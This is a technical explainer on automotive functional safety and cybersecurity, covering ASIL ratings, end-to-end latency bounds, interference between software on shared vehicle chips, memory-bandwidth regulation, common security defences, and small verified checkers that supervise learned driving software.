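ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to manage a vehicle's cybersecurity risk from concept to decommissioning (ISO, 2021). It would apply if someone deliberately dazzled the camera with a laser, although the effect on the image might resemble that of low sun. The first edition, from August 2021, is still current. Work on the next edition would start in 2026 and take at least three years, according to *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), a presentation from the parts supplier Eaton. The working group has also prepared a specification for cybersecurity assurance levels, which scale the rigour of the security work. The specification was expected to be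 published in early 2026, according to *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) from HORIBA MIRA, an engineering and testing company.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers topics including training data, the testing of trained models and their monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. The missed wheelchair user would also count as a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, so the two documents overlap. Carmakers also need ISO 26262 for the hardware that runs the model.

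### A worked ASIL rating

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains the rating as the sum of three scores. Engineers score how badly the event could hurt people (severity, S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (exposure, E0 to E4) and how hard it would be for an average driver to prevent the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any class, gives QM ("quality management"), which requires only ordinary good engineering.

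A faulty lane-keeping function might steer towards oncoming traffic on a country road. People could die, so the severity is S3. Cars drive on such roads very often, so the exposure is E4. If the steering motor is so weak that nearly any driver can hold the wheel against it, the controllability might be C1. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. If most drivers could not overpower the motor, the controllability would be C3, and the sum of 10 would give ASIL D.

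A designer can therefore lower the rating by fitting a weaker motor, but only if someone is holding the wheel. Schildbach notes that the controllability class generally rises to C3 from automation Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may not be able to intervene. The same motor would then need ASIL D, even with the car and road unchanged.

ASIL D sets a hardware target of at most 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours. At that rate, a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would have four such failures a year for one safety goal. Schildbach considers the standard's failure rates generally too high for the public to accept automated cars, but adds that real systems do far better than these targets.

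Software has no comparable rate, because it does not wear out and a bug is present in every car that runs it. Having two teams write the same program separately helps only to a limited extent, since they tend to make the same mistakes. The standard therefore regulates how companies specify, write and test software, with stricter requirements at higher ASILs.

Schildbach's main objection to applying the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011) to automated driving is that it tacitly assumed a car is safe once it has switched off a faulty function. That assumption holds for stability control, because the driver still has ordinary brakes, but when no one is driving, switching off is itself dangerous. Schildbach expected the 2018 edition to address this by treating availability as a safety property.

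### Average, worst case, jitter and data age

End-to-end latency is the time from an event in the world to the actuator's response. Suppose a loop responds to four events after 100, 100, 100 and 500 milliseconds. The average latency is 200 milliseconds, which matches none of the four responses. The longest observed latency is 500 milliseconds, but the true worst case may be longer because the test might not have included the worst combination of conditions. Jitter, the variation in latency, is a separate problem because a controller tuned for a delay of 100 milliseconds can start to overcorrect when the delay suddenly rises to 500.

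Data age is the time since the sensor took the measurement on which the actuator's present command depends. It is measured back from the actuator rather than forward from an event, and it grows until a command based on newer data arrives. A planner that runs ten times a second may respond quickly, but the brakes then follow its last plan for another tenth of a second.

Researchers long analysed the maximum reaction time and the maximum data age of a cause-effect chain separately. *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains*, a tutorial by Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2024), presents a proof that the two are always equal, provided that data age is measured until newer data take effect. One bound therefore covers both how late the car may react and how old its information may be.

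### A bound for tasks that do not wait for one another

Programs in a control loop often run at fixed intervals, each on its own schedule. An engineer can still calculate an upper limit on the total delay from each program's period T, the time between one run and the next, and its worst-case response time R, the longest time from when a run is due until it finishes. R includes waiting for other programs and any slowdown from sharing memory with them, so it can be far longer than the computation itself.

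*Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (Teper, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which four camera tasks share one processor core with three other tasks. Each camera task needs 16 milliseconds of computation every 84 milliseconds. Its worst-case response time is 83.66 milliseconds, so it can finish as little as 0.34 milliseconds before it is due again.

The bound follows from a short argument, if each run reads its input when it starts and writes its result when it finishes. Suppose new data reach the first task just after it has read its input. The current run misses them, but the next one is due within T₁. That run cannot start before it is due, so it will read the new data, and it finishes at most R₁ later. The first task therefore passes on its result within T₁ + R₁. The same reasoning applies to the second task from the moment that result appears,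 and so on to the end of the chain. For n tasks the total latency L is

L ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ) = Σ(Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

The argument does not depend on when the tasks start relative to one another, so the bound holds for computers whose clocks are not synchronised. Günzel and colleagues trace it to work from 2007, and Teper and colleagues add that it is valid with any correct limit on the response times.

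The following chain, with invented but plausible numbers, could brake for an obstacle on a motorway.

| Task | Period T (ms) | Worst-case response time R (ms) | T + R (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 33 | 10 | 43 |
| Perception | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Planning | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Control | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Brake unit | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 203 | 114 | 317 |

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 10.6 metres in 317 milliseconds. Network delays and the time the brakes need to build up pressure add to that distance.

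Almost two thirds of the total is waiting, so an engineer who looks only at how fast the programs compute will miss most of the delay. If every task became due at exactly the right moment, the same programs would respond within 114 milliseconds. With random timing and every run taking its full response time, the average would be about 216 milliseconds. Running the planner every 70 milliseconds instead of every 100 would lower the bound by 30 milliseconds without making any program faster, as long as the processor has the capacity.

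Knowing more about the system can tighten the bound. Günzel and colleagues refine it for two neighbouring tasks on the same processor when the later one has lower priority. The later task has to wait for the earlier one to finish, so part of its waiting overlaps with the earlier task's response time and should not be counted twice. If perception and planning shared a processor in this way, the bound would fall by 40 milliseconds to 277. They also show that engineers can cut a chain into pieces, find a limit for each and add the results. This suits the car industry, where one company may know the timing of the brake unit and another the timing of the planner.

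All this assumes that tasks run in every period. Teper and colleagues tested the assumption on ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework that passes messages between robot programs and decides when they run. With seven tasks on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the standard schedulers repeatedly skipped runs, in some cases 10% of them. With small changes, one of these schedulers skipped none. In the motorway example, skipping one planning run could add a 100-millisecond delay, during which the car would travel another 3.3 metres.

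### When a program that finishes early delays the reaction

Measuring a system while every program takes its longest possible time may not reveal the worst-case end-to-end latency. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a small example.

In one example, a sensing task runs every 2 time units on a single processor, which it shares with an output task and an unrelated task that each run every 6. The unrelated task has priority over the output task. When every task takes its maximum time, the unrelated task keeps the processor busy, and the output task cannot start until time 5.5. By then the sensing task has taken measurements at times 0, 2 and 4, so the output can reflect all three. The longest reaction time is 8 time units.

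If the unrelated task finishes early once, the output task starts at about 1.5 and can only use the measurement from time 0. An event just after time 0 first appears in the measurement at time 2, too late for this output, and the next output is not ready until time 12. The reaction time grows from 8 to 12 because a task outside the chain finished early.

The bound Σ(T + R) remains safe here. The sensing task contributes 2 + 1 and the output task 6 + 6, for a total of 15. This is pessimistic, but a test with every program at its slowest would have given 8, which is too low. An update that makes one program faster could also delay a function it did not change.

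Zhu and colleagues remove the effect by fixing in advance which run of one task reads from which run of another. The slowest case is then the one in which every program takes its maximum time. In their experiments, this lowered the maximum reaction time by 9 to 12% on average and jitter by 53 to 68%.

### Fixing the times at which programs and networks send data

Logical execution time is an older way to make timing predictable. A task reads its input exactly at its scheduled start time and releases its result at its deadline D, even if it finished much earlier. As long as every task meets its deadline, changes in computing time don't affect when data move through the chain.

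The drawback is extra delay. Günzel and colleagues give the corresponding bound as Σ(Tᵢ + Dᵢ). If each task in the motorway example has until its next run to finish, then D equals T and the bound is 406 milliseconds, or 13.5 metres at 120 km/h. Shorter deadlines lower the bound, but a deadline cannot safely be shorter than the worst-case response time, so the bound never drops below the original 317 milliseconds. *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) is one of several attempts to reduce this delay while keeping the predictable timing. The extra three metres may be too much for a brake function, but predictable timing may be worth a small delay in a function that several companies will keep updating.

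Messages between computers also need limits on delay. On ordinary Ethernet, a brake request could wait behind a raw camera image, which takes 24 milliseconds to send at one gigabit per second. Time-sensitive networking, a family of Ethernet standards, prevents this. Devices first synchronise their clocks to within a very small error. Each switch, the device that forwards messages between cables, then keeps separate queues for different kinds of traffic and opens and closes them on a repeating schedule. When the time slot for brake messages begins, the camera queue is already closed, so the line is free.

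Much of the benefit comes from giving brake messages priority. A large image travels as many packets of about 1,500 bytes, and each occupies a gigabit link for only 12 microseconds. With priority, a brake message waits at most for the packet already on the line and for other urgent messages. The schedule removes most of the remaining uncertainty, which matters more on slower links or across many switches. Neither priority nor the schedule shortens the time that programs spend computing or waiting for their next run, which accounts for all 317 milliseconds in the motorway example.

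The shared clock may save more time than the scheduled queues, because it lets sensors and programs work in step. Suppose every task in the motorway example ran on a common 100-millisecond cycle and started as soon as its data arrived. An event would wait at most 100 milliseconds for the next camera image and then take 114 milliseconds to pass through the chain. The worst-case delay would be 214 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 7.1 metres. That is shorter than the worst case in the original example, even though the camera would take a third as many images.

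### Latencies measured on two driving systems

Saito and colleagues at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda built a production driving computer on this principle. It has two eight-core general-purpose chips and two chips for neural networks, and it takes input from several cameras, a lidar and five radars. In an earlier version, a program merged the results of all the perception programs on a fixed 100-millisecond cycle, so one late result could delay the merge by a whole cycle. The newer version labels all data with the time the front camera took its picture. The merging program starts as soon as the main results with the same label arrive, and it adjusts less important results, such as road signs, to that time.

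He and Shi measured a very different system, a full-size automated car running Autoware, an open-source driving program built on ROS 2. Its computer had a 32-core server processor, and its sensors included seven cameras and a lidar that scanned ten times a second. They recorded five ten-minute runs.

| | Sony Honda computer | Autoware car |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from | Camera shutter | After the sensors had captured their data |
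| Measured to | Planner output | Planner output |
| Average | 296 ms | 522 ms |
| Standard deviation | 15 ms | 123 ms |
| 99% of responses within | Not given | 1,037 ms |
| Slowest | Not given | 1,418 ms |

Neither measurement includes the actuators, so a complete loop would take longer. The two systems also drove in different conditions, so the table is not a fair comparison between them.

The Autoware figures show that the average delay is a poor guide to the worst case. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 17 metres during the average delay and 47 metres during the longest. One response in a hundred took more than a second. At that rate, a system that plans ten times a second would have such a delay about every ten seconds. The extreme values may be unreliable, because one stage of the chain has a 99th-percentile figure higher than its listed maximum, which is impossible.

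About 70% of the average delay came from passing data between programs on the same computer. He and Shi's alternative lets programs share sensor data in memory and overwrites old data as soon as new data arrives, because for braking, having the latest image matters more than having every image. When they installed it in the module that works out the car's position, the module's output rose from 7.5 to 9.5 results per second. From measurements of the other connections, they projected that using it throughout would reduce the average delay to 290 milliseconds. They projected a reduction of 318 milliseconds in the slowest case, which would still leave a delay of about 1.1 seconds.

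The Sony Honda computer was much steadier, averaging 54 milliseconds below its design limit of 350. But its designers measured it in stationary and predefined situations, and say that dense traffic could increase the variation. They have not proved a worst-case delay. The design also depends on cameras and lidar capturing data at the same moment. When the engineers ran it without that synchronisation, delays spread down the chain, and some programs ran too long while others stopped before they had finished.

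Engineers have many partial remedies for such problems, including better schedulers, real-time operating systems, and tools that track each message's age and report missed deadlines as the car drives. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), which surveys this work, finds that each remedy improves timing in one layer of the system. No combination of them can yet fully guarantee the safety of a complete driving system.

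## Keeping faults and attackers away from safety functions on a shared computer

A brake ECU keeps working when the entertainment unit crashes because the two share little except a network. On a central computer, the braking logic and entertainment apps may run on one chip and share processor cores, main memory and caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). A badly written app can then corrupt or slow the braking logic without sending it any messages.

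Mixed criticality means running software of different safety levels on one computer. Cockpit controllers available since 2018 run the instrument display, rated ASIL B, on the same chip as Android entertainment software, which is QM, according to *The Next Step in Mixed-Criticality Processing* by the parts supplier Aptiv. Aptiv says this cuts system cost by 20%. The cockpit is a fairly easy case because both programs need the same graphics processor. Aptiv notes that driver assistance has very different hardware and software needs.

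Control loops need predictable timing, which is harder to achieve on central driving computers because the designers of fast chips aim for high average speed. Rehm, Seitter and colleagues (2021), in *The Road towards Predictable Automotive High-Performance Platforms*, cite a measurement on an Nvidia Tegra X1 chip in which the average time to read from memory varied by a factor of up to eight. In their view, centralisation replaces the difficulty of managing many separate computers with that of managing shared hardware.

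### Interference through memory, time and messages

Separate boxes largely provided what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. Under the definition in TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), the braking logic is free from interference from the app store if no failure of the app store can make the braking logic fail. The requirement applies in only one direction, so the app store may stop working when the braking software fails. If engineers cannot show this separation, ISO 26262 requires them to develop the app store to the same ASIL as the braking logic, which no app developer could afford.

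The standard distinguishes three types of interference, the first of which is through memory. Suppose a bug in a music app writes past the end of a list and changes the requested deceleration stored next to it. The car then brakes at 0.2 metres per second squared instead of 2.

Interference can also affect timing and execution. An app stuck in an endless loop may hold a processor core and delay the brake control task, which is due every 10 milliseconds. *Classic and Adaptive AUTOSAR in MILS terms* lists other faults of this type, including deadlock, in which two programs each wait for the other and neither continues.

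The remaining type concerns the exchange of information. For example, a faulty navigation program might fill a shared message queue, causing the operating system to discard the next brake request.

A program can disturb others on the same computer even when it has no fault. A game that loads a large map as intended can delay the braking logic as much as a faulty game can. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) explains that shared resources create timing dependencies between services that never call each other. A database of data flows, like the one for BMW's features, would not contain these dependencies.

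### Protection from the processor core to the message

The first protection is in the processor, where two cores can run in lockstep, executing the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. If radiation or wear flips a bit in one core, the results differ and the chip can stop before a wrong value reaches the brakes. Lockstep does not detect software bugs, because they produce the same wrong result on both cores. In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for robots and automated cars. Its twelve cores are of a type that supports lockstep, but pairing them all would leave the equivalent of six cores.

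The safety overview from AUTOSAR (2024) also covers a cheaper method, which is to run test programs on the cores and memory from time to time. These tests find permanent damage but can miss a bit that flips once between two tests.

Many central chips also contain a separate microcontroller section. The braking logic can run there while image recognition runs on the large cores, which restores much of the isolation that separate boxes provided. The isolation is incomplete because the two sections may still share a power supply. Microcontrollers are also not guaranteed to be predictable, since they increasingly have several cores. *Shared Resource Contention in MCUs* investigates how these cores compete for shared resources, a problem that microcontrollers did not previously have.

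A memory protection unit, or the more flexible memory management unit in larger processors, checks every address a program uses against a list of areas the program may read or write. If the music app tries to write to the braking data, the hardware blocks the write and the operating system can stop the app. Only software in a privileged mode can change the list. Graphics processors and network chips can reach memory without going through a core, so they need a similar unit, called an IOMMU. Programs share the IOMMU too, and *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) identifies it as another source of delay, mainly for small transfers.

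Engineers can reserve a core for the braking logic to protect its processor time. However, Rehm and colleagues note that cores usually come in clusters of two or four that share a cache, so an app on another core in the cluster can still push the braking data out of it. Cache partitioning prevents this by reserving part of the cache for each program. Some chips do this in hardware, while on others the operating system or hypervisor chooses memory addresses so that each program's data lands in a different part of the cache, which is called cache colouring.

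A hypervisor divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a type 2 hypervisor runs as a program on an ordinary operating system such as Linux. If that operating system crashes, every virtual machine stops. Mauser and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that type 1 is more efficient and gives the strongest freedom from interference.

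The choice also changes the trusted base, the set of components on which a safety property depends. With a type 2 hypervisor, safe braking would depend on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. A type 1 hypervisor, such as L4Re, can be much smaller. L4Re, which Nitsche and colleagues are extending in their project on updates, builds on a microkernel, a minimal operating-system core, and lets each program access only what it has been explicitly granted. It already has a safety certification.

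Containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, use fewer resources than virtual machines, but all containers on one operating system share its kernel. Developers of automotive computers therefore typically run containers on top of a hypervisor.

A type 1 hypervisor lets a real-time operating system run beside Linux. Mauser and colleagues describe designs in which the real-time system controls the actuators and monitors the computer, while Linux recognises objects. These designs divide the work this way because a small real-time system can meet a high ASIL much more easily than Linux can. An operating system decides when a safety program runs and can therefore make it fail, so it "inherits" the program's ASIL (*AUTOSAR Functional Safety Do they rule each other out*, 2014).

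AUTOSAR has a similar division between its two platforms. Classic, from 2003, runs a fixed set of tasks on microcontrollers. Adaptive, from 2017, runs on powerful processors and lets programs find and use one another's services while the car is running. Classic has robust safety mechanisms, but freedom from interference remains a significant challenge on Adaptive, according to *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025).

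A watchdog is a timer, often on a separate chip, that detects when a program has stopped working properly. The brake control task might report to the watchdog in each run after reading its inputs, after calculating the pressure and after sending the command. If a report is late or out of order, the watchdog can restart the program or alert another computer. It cannot detect a wrongly calculated pressure, and it reacts only after something has gone wrong.

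Messages between virtual machines need the same counters and checksums as messages on a bus. Mauser and colleagues also describe one-way data containers, which are areas of memory that one side can write to and the other can only read. The navigation app can read the car's speed from such a container but cannot write to it, which fits the requirement that the app must not interfere with safety functions.

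### What the Mauser review leaves open

Mauser and colleagues, from Daimler Truck and the Technical University of Munich, searched one scientific literature database and found 97 studies. They kept the 21 that were peer-reviewed, written in English or German, published between 2010 and 2024, and relevant to mixed-criticality software on central car computers. The lead author read all 21, and three colleagues each read a third of them as a check.

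They used these studies to assemble an example architecture for a single chip. It starts with partitioned, partly redundant hardware and adds layers for virtualisation, operating systems, communication and applications, using the mechanisms described above. It gives designers a useful list of options and shows where each belongs.

But it is a drawing, and Mauser and colleagues did not build it, measure its timing, or show that the mechanisms still work when combined. They excluded industry reports that were not peer-reviewed and could not access some other papers. They say the lack of public industry data makes it harder to validate recent designs, so carmakers may have solved some of these problems, or found new ones, without publishing their results.

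Virtualisation largely guarantees isolation in space, meaning memory, but not in time. Even when a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own cores and its own memory area, the machines all still wait for the same memory chips. The review, citing two of the studies, says that virtualisation guarantees both kinds of isolation, which is too strong a claim about time.

### Measured slowdown on an automotive chip

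*Memory Utilization-Based Dynamic Bandwidth Regulation for Temporal Isolation in Multi-Cores* measures this effect on the S32V234, an NXP vision processor for cars. Saeed, Dasari and colleagues, most of whom work at Bosch, ran a program representing the safety function on one core while a program on another core constantly wrote to memory. The two cores did not share a cache, so the slowdown came from main memory alone.

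Six programs filled the safety role, including one that tracks objects through a video and one that groups laser-scanner points into objects. On average, they took 1.20 times as long to run as they did alone. The object tracker slowed the most, taking 1.35 times as long.

Saeed and colleagues then compared three ways of limiting the neighbour. The simplest gives each core a fixed memory budget and suspends the core when its budget runs out. The other two adjust the neighbour's budget every millisecond, based either on how much data the cores are moving or on how busy the memory is. The table shows average run times as multiples of the time each program takes when it runs alone.

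| Limit on the neighbour | Safety program | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Fixed budgets | 1.04 | 9.98 |
| Adjusted to data rate | 1.02 | 5.21 |
| Adjusted to how busy memory is | 1.02 | 2.51 |

A slowdown of this size can make a task miss its deadline. In the motorway example from the previous section, the perception task had a response time of 40 milliseconds and a period of 50 milliseconds. If engineers had measured that response time on an otherwise idle chip, a slowdown by a factor of 1.35 would raise it to 54 milliseconds, and the task would still be running when its next run was due.

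With ordinary programs as neighbours, the average slowdown without any limit was only a factor of 1.06. The constant writer is deliberately extreme, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover such cases. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such guarantee, because they do not prove a bound and their method can respond only after measured memory use has risen. They aim to keep the memory 80% busy to leave a margin. When they raised the target to 95%, the safety program slowed by 10%.

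Updates make this harder because a car that receives new apps after sale has no fixed list of programs whose combinations engineers could measure. Saeed and colleagues consider it infeasible or too expensive to examine every possible combination at design time.

### The price of strict partitions

In the table, fixed budgets kept the safety program running at almost full speed, but the neighbouring program took ten times as long, largely because the budgets were always set for the worst case.

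Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, explain why the worst case is so bad. Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, and each bank stores its data in rows. A bank needs about 60 nanoseconds to finish with one row and open another. If every request happens to need a new row in the same bank, the memory delivers one block of 64 bytes every 60 nanoseconds:

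64 bytes ÷ 60 nanoseconds ≈ 1.07 gigabytes per second

The measured memory bandwidth in this situation was 1.04 gigabytes per second on a Jetson Orin AGX, a development computer with NVIDIA's Orin chip. Its peak is 204.8 gigabytes per second, almost 200 times as much. Chip makers have raised the peak mainly by adding memory banks (the Orin computer has 256), but the time to change rows has hardly improved in several generations of memory.

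A designer who wants a strict guarantee can therefore allocate only about 1 gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth. The two-megapixel camera described earlier produces 90 megabytes per second, so just writing the images from eleven such cameras to memory would use 990 megabytes per second, nearly all of the guaranteed amount. In normal operation, the same chip could handle far more.

Cache partitions have drawbacks as well. *H-MBR* (2025) notes that cache colouring may leave space unused when a program's load is light or variable. Rehm and colleagues point out that a program with a smaller share of the cache has to fetch more data from main memory, which adds to the congestion there. A partition that protects the braking logic from interference in the cache may therefore delay its access to main memory.

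Pradhan and colleagues found that reserving part of the cache for a program can speed it up or slow it down, depending on what runs beside it. They ran an object tracker on the RK3568, a general-purpose embedded chip, beside a program that kept reading memory. The tracker took 1.28 times as long as it did alone, and reserving half the cache for it reduced this to 1.08. When the other program wrote to memory instead, the tracker took 1.59 times as long without a partition and 2.8 times as long with a quarter of the cache reserved for it. Long runs of writes bypass the cache on this chip, so the partition reduced the cache available to the tracker and gave it little protection.

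On Orin, partitioning one level of cache helped less than on the other chips because all twelve cores share another level that the partition does not cover. In one test, reserving a quarter or half of the cache made the protected program slower than having no partition. Moving the disturbing program to a different cluster of four cores left only a minimal slowdown. Using separate clusters is probably the simplest good option for a designer using such a chip, but it reserves a third of the cores for safety software that may need only a fraction of their capacity.

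Better hardware could reduce the waste. Sullivan and colleagues designed a regulator that gives the less critical programs a separate budget for each memory bank, so they can use all the banks at once without overloading any of them. In a simulated chip with eight banks and a budget of 53 megabytes per second, an ordinary regulator applies that limit to the whole memory, while theirs allows up to 424 across all eight. The less critical programs ran 5.74 times as fast on average, and the protected program took at most 1.13 times as long as it did alone. *AXI-REALM* (2023) presents a regulator for the connections inside a chip. It cut the worst-case delay of a memory access from 264 clock cycles to under eight and increased the chip area by 2.45%. Both regulators need new hardware, so a software update cannot add them to cars already on the road.

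How much waste is acceptable depends on the function. An emergency-braking task that needs little memory can have a strict reservation without much waste. Perception software that reads from a dozen cameras may need most of the memory bandwidth, so a designer may have to accept measured evidence instead of a strict bound, or give the software its own chip.

### When the interference is deliberate

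An attacker can look for the worst possible combination of events, which random faults rarely produce. Sullivan and colleagues wrote programs designed to cause as much memory contention as possible. On a Raspberry Pi 5 hobby computer, these slowed another program by a factor of 88 while moving less than 440 megabytes per second. The attack programs that moved the most data caused the smallest slowdowns. A regulator that only measures how much data a program moves would therefore miss the problem unless its limit were extremely low. The Raspberry Pi result does not predict how large the slowdown would be in a car, but contention of this kind also caused large slowdowns on Orin.

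To exploit this, an attacker must first run a program on the car's computer. A connected car's attack surface, the set of points through which someone might get in, includes the mobile modem, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, the diagnostic socket, installed apps and the servers that send updates. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) argues that software-defined vehicles have a larger attack surface than older cars because they have more connections, more software from outside companies and more frequent changes. The telematics unit, which contains the modem, also exposes the central computer to the outside world.

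Connectivity gives attackers more ways into a car, and running functions on a shared computer affects how far they can get once inside. Sghaier and colleagues are particularly concerned about an attacker who takes over a program with few privileges, such as a media player, and then reaches a safety function, such as collision avoidance. In a car with separate ECUs for the two functions, the attacker has to get messages through a gateway and then deceive or take over the brake ECU. If both functions run on one chip, a flaw in the hypervisor could let the attacker reach collision avoidance without sending any messages over the car's network.

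### What four common defences protect

Carmakers combine several defences because each leaves a gap.

| Defence | What it protects | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The software that loads when the computer starts | An attack on genuine software while it runs |
| Signed messages | The origin and content of a message | A false message from a sender the attacker controls |
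| Network segmentation | Parts of the network the attacker has not reached | Misuse of a permitted connection |
| Intrusion detection | The carmaker's ability to notice and respond | An attack that resembles normal traffic |

Secure boot depends on a key, or a fingerprint of one, that the manufacturer stores permanently in the chip. When the computer starts, the chip uses it to check the digital signature of the first program. That program checks the hypervisor, and the hypervisor checks the operating systems. If any check fails, startup stops. On a mixed-criticality computer, the hypervisor check matters most, because a modified hypervisor could remove every partition before the braking software starts.

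The receiver of a signed message usually detects forgeries by checking a message authentication code, which sender and receiver both calculate with the same secret key. A standard CAN message has room for only eight bytes of data, so designers shorten the code. A three-byte code has about 16.8 million possible values, and an attacker who sent 100 guesses a second would need roughly two days on average to get one accepted. If a brake ECU stopped accepting messages from the apparent sender after a few wrong codes, guessing would become impractical, but an attacker could deliberately send wrong codes to block genuine requests. A counter in the protected part of the message lets the receiver reject a valid request that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

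Segmentation limits which parts of the car can communicate. Virtual local area networks, which Mauser and colleagues list among the ways to achieve freedom from interference, divide one physical Ethernet network into several that cannot exchange messages directly. The entertainment system and the brakes can use the same cable while a gateway passes only an approved list of messages between them. Segmentation also confines accidental faults, such as a broken program that floods its own part of the network.

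Intrusion detection looks for unusual behaviour, such as a message that arrives twice as often as it should. On a bus that carries 2,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags only one in a million would raise about seven false alarms for every hour of driving. A car can't ignore its driver-assistance computer that often, so for most alarms it makes more sense to record the event and report it to the carmaker. Some detectors use machine learning, and Sghaier and colleagues cite research in which attackers made such detectors classify malicious traffic as harmless.

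### Whether centralisation makes a car more secure

Nitsche and colleagues write that centralisation improves safety and security, but they give no measurements to support this. They also list new vulnerabilities among the challenges of cars whose software keeps changing. Sghaier and colleagues say that many separate ECUs behind a central gateway make it hard to apply security measures centrally, but also that software-defined vehicles are more vulnerable to severe attacks.

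Centralisation makes a car's software easier to maintain, because a carmaker with a few computers has fewer kinds of software to monitor and can fix a flaw without waiting for dozens of suppliers. A powerful processor can also run cryptography that would overload a small ECU. These advantages depend on the carmaker continuing to send patches, perhaps for fifteen years or more after selling the car.

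Older cars are also a weaker standard of comparison than they may seem, because separate control units give little protection against forged messages once a thief has reached the network cable. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 by attacking its internal CAN network.

A shared computer also concentrates risk. The same computer now connects to the outside world and controls steering and braking, and a single flaw in its hypervisor could affect everything that runs on it. If a million cars run the same version, an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Separate ECUs can share this last problem, because a supplier may sell the same ECU to several carmakers, but a flaw in a seat controller does much less damage.

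Neither paper compares how often attackers succeed against the two kinds of car, so the net effect of centralisation on security is uncertain. Centralisation probably makes successful attacks rarer and easier to repair in a well-maintained car, but more harmful when they happen. How much more harmful depends largely on the brake and steering units. If these units carry out any request with a valid signature, an attacker who controls the central computer can brake and steer the car. A brake ECU that runs its own anti-lock control and a steering unit that enforces its own limits at each speed would still block some of the most dangerous commands, but neither could recognise an unjustified request for moderate braking.

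## How a small checker can supervise learned driving software

A brake or steering unit has no information about surrounding traffic, so it cannot check whether a request to brake or turn makes sense. The primary driving system, the complex and usually learned software that normally drives the car, has to make that judgement. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that carmakers use learned software because nobody can write a rule for every situation on the road. The most radical version is an end-to-end model, a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. According to GM's *Compound AI*, such models cope better with new situations than software built from separate modules, but modules are easier to test and certify.

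Engineers cannot verify a large neural network line by line, because its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers rather than readable instructions. They also have no precise specification to verify it against, because developers use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Certified Control* and suggest leaving the network unverified and having a much smaller program, the checker, examine each action the network proposes before it reaches the actuators.

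### The argument for a small trusted base

One safety property might be that the car never drives into a stationary obstacle in its lane. This property holds whatever the network does, provided that the checker blocks every command that would make such a crash unavoidable and a fallback can then stop the car. The trusted base contains the checker, the fallback, their sensors, the brakes and the hardware that keeps them all running, but not the network.

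This division also saves money. Törngren and colleagues note that when a monitor is responsible for detecting violations, the main driving software can carry a lower ASIL.

The argument holds only if the checker is simpler than the network, has enough information, acts in time and fails independently. If any of these conditions is not met, the network must return to the trusted base or the property no longer holds.

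The checker needs to be simple because proving software correct takes so much work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. If the checker contained its own large neural network, engineers would be unable to verify either it or the driving software.

Giving a simple checker enough information is harder. If the checker relies on the network's list of nearby objects, it will also miss any pedestrian the network failed to detect. If it interprets the raw sensor data itself, it may need perception software as complex as the network's.

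A checker also takes time. Jackson and colleagues built one for lane markings that needed 0.18 seconds per check on a laptop. A car at 120 km/h travels 6 metres in that time. Intel's *Design for Security*, part of the documentation for an open-source checking library, requires each check to finish before the next command to the actuators is due. It makes the company that installs the library responsible for ensuring this, which is difficult if other programs on the same chip can slow the check down.

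Combining programs that fail independently can make errors much rarer. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, describes three programs that determine where the lane is. A primary program makes a prediction, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback's prediction replaces it if the guardian rejects it. The combined result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail at once. If each fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of this is at most about 3ε². If each fails once per thousand predictions, the combination fails at most about three times in a million.

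But if a tenth of the primary program's failures happen in fog that also causes errors in the guardian, that shared cause alone produces 100 wrong results per million, more than thirty times the earlier figure. Reducing shared causes may therefore improve safety more than improving any one of the programs.

### Simplex and the doer/checker pattern

The Simplex architecture runs two controllers in parallel. One is designed for high performance and may contain a neural network. The other is simple, conservative and carefully verified. The designer defines a safe region, the set of states in which the system is within its limits and nothing has crashed. A smaller recovery region inside it contains the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The system switches to the simple controller when it reaches the edge of the recovery region.

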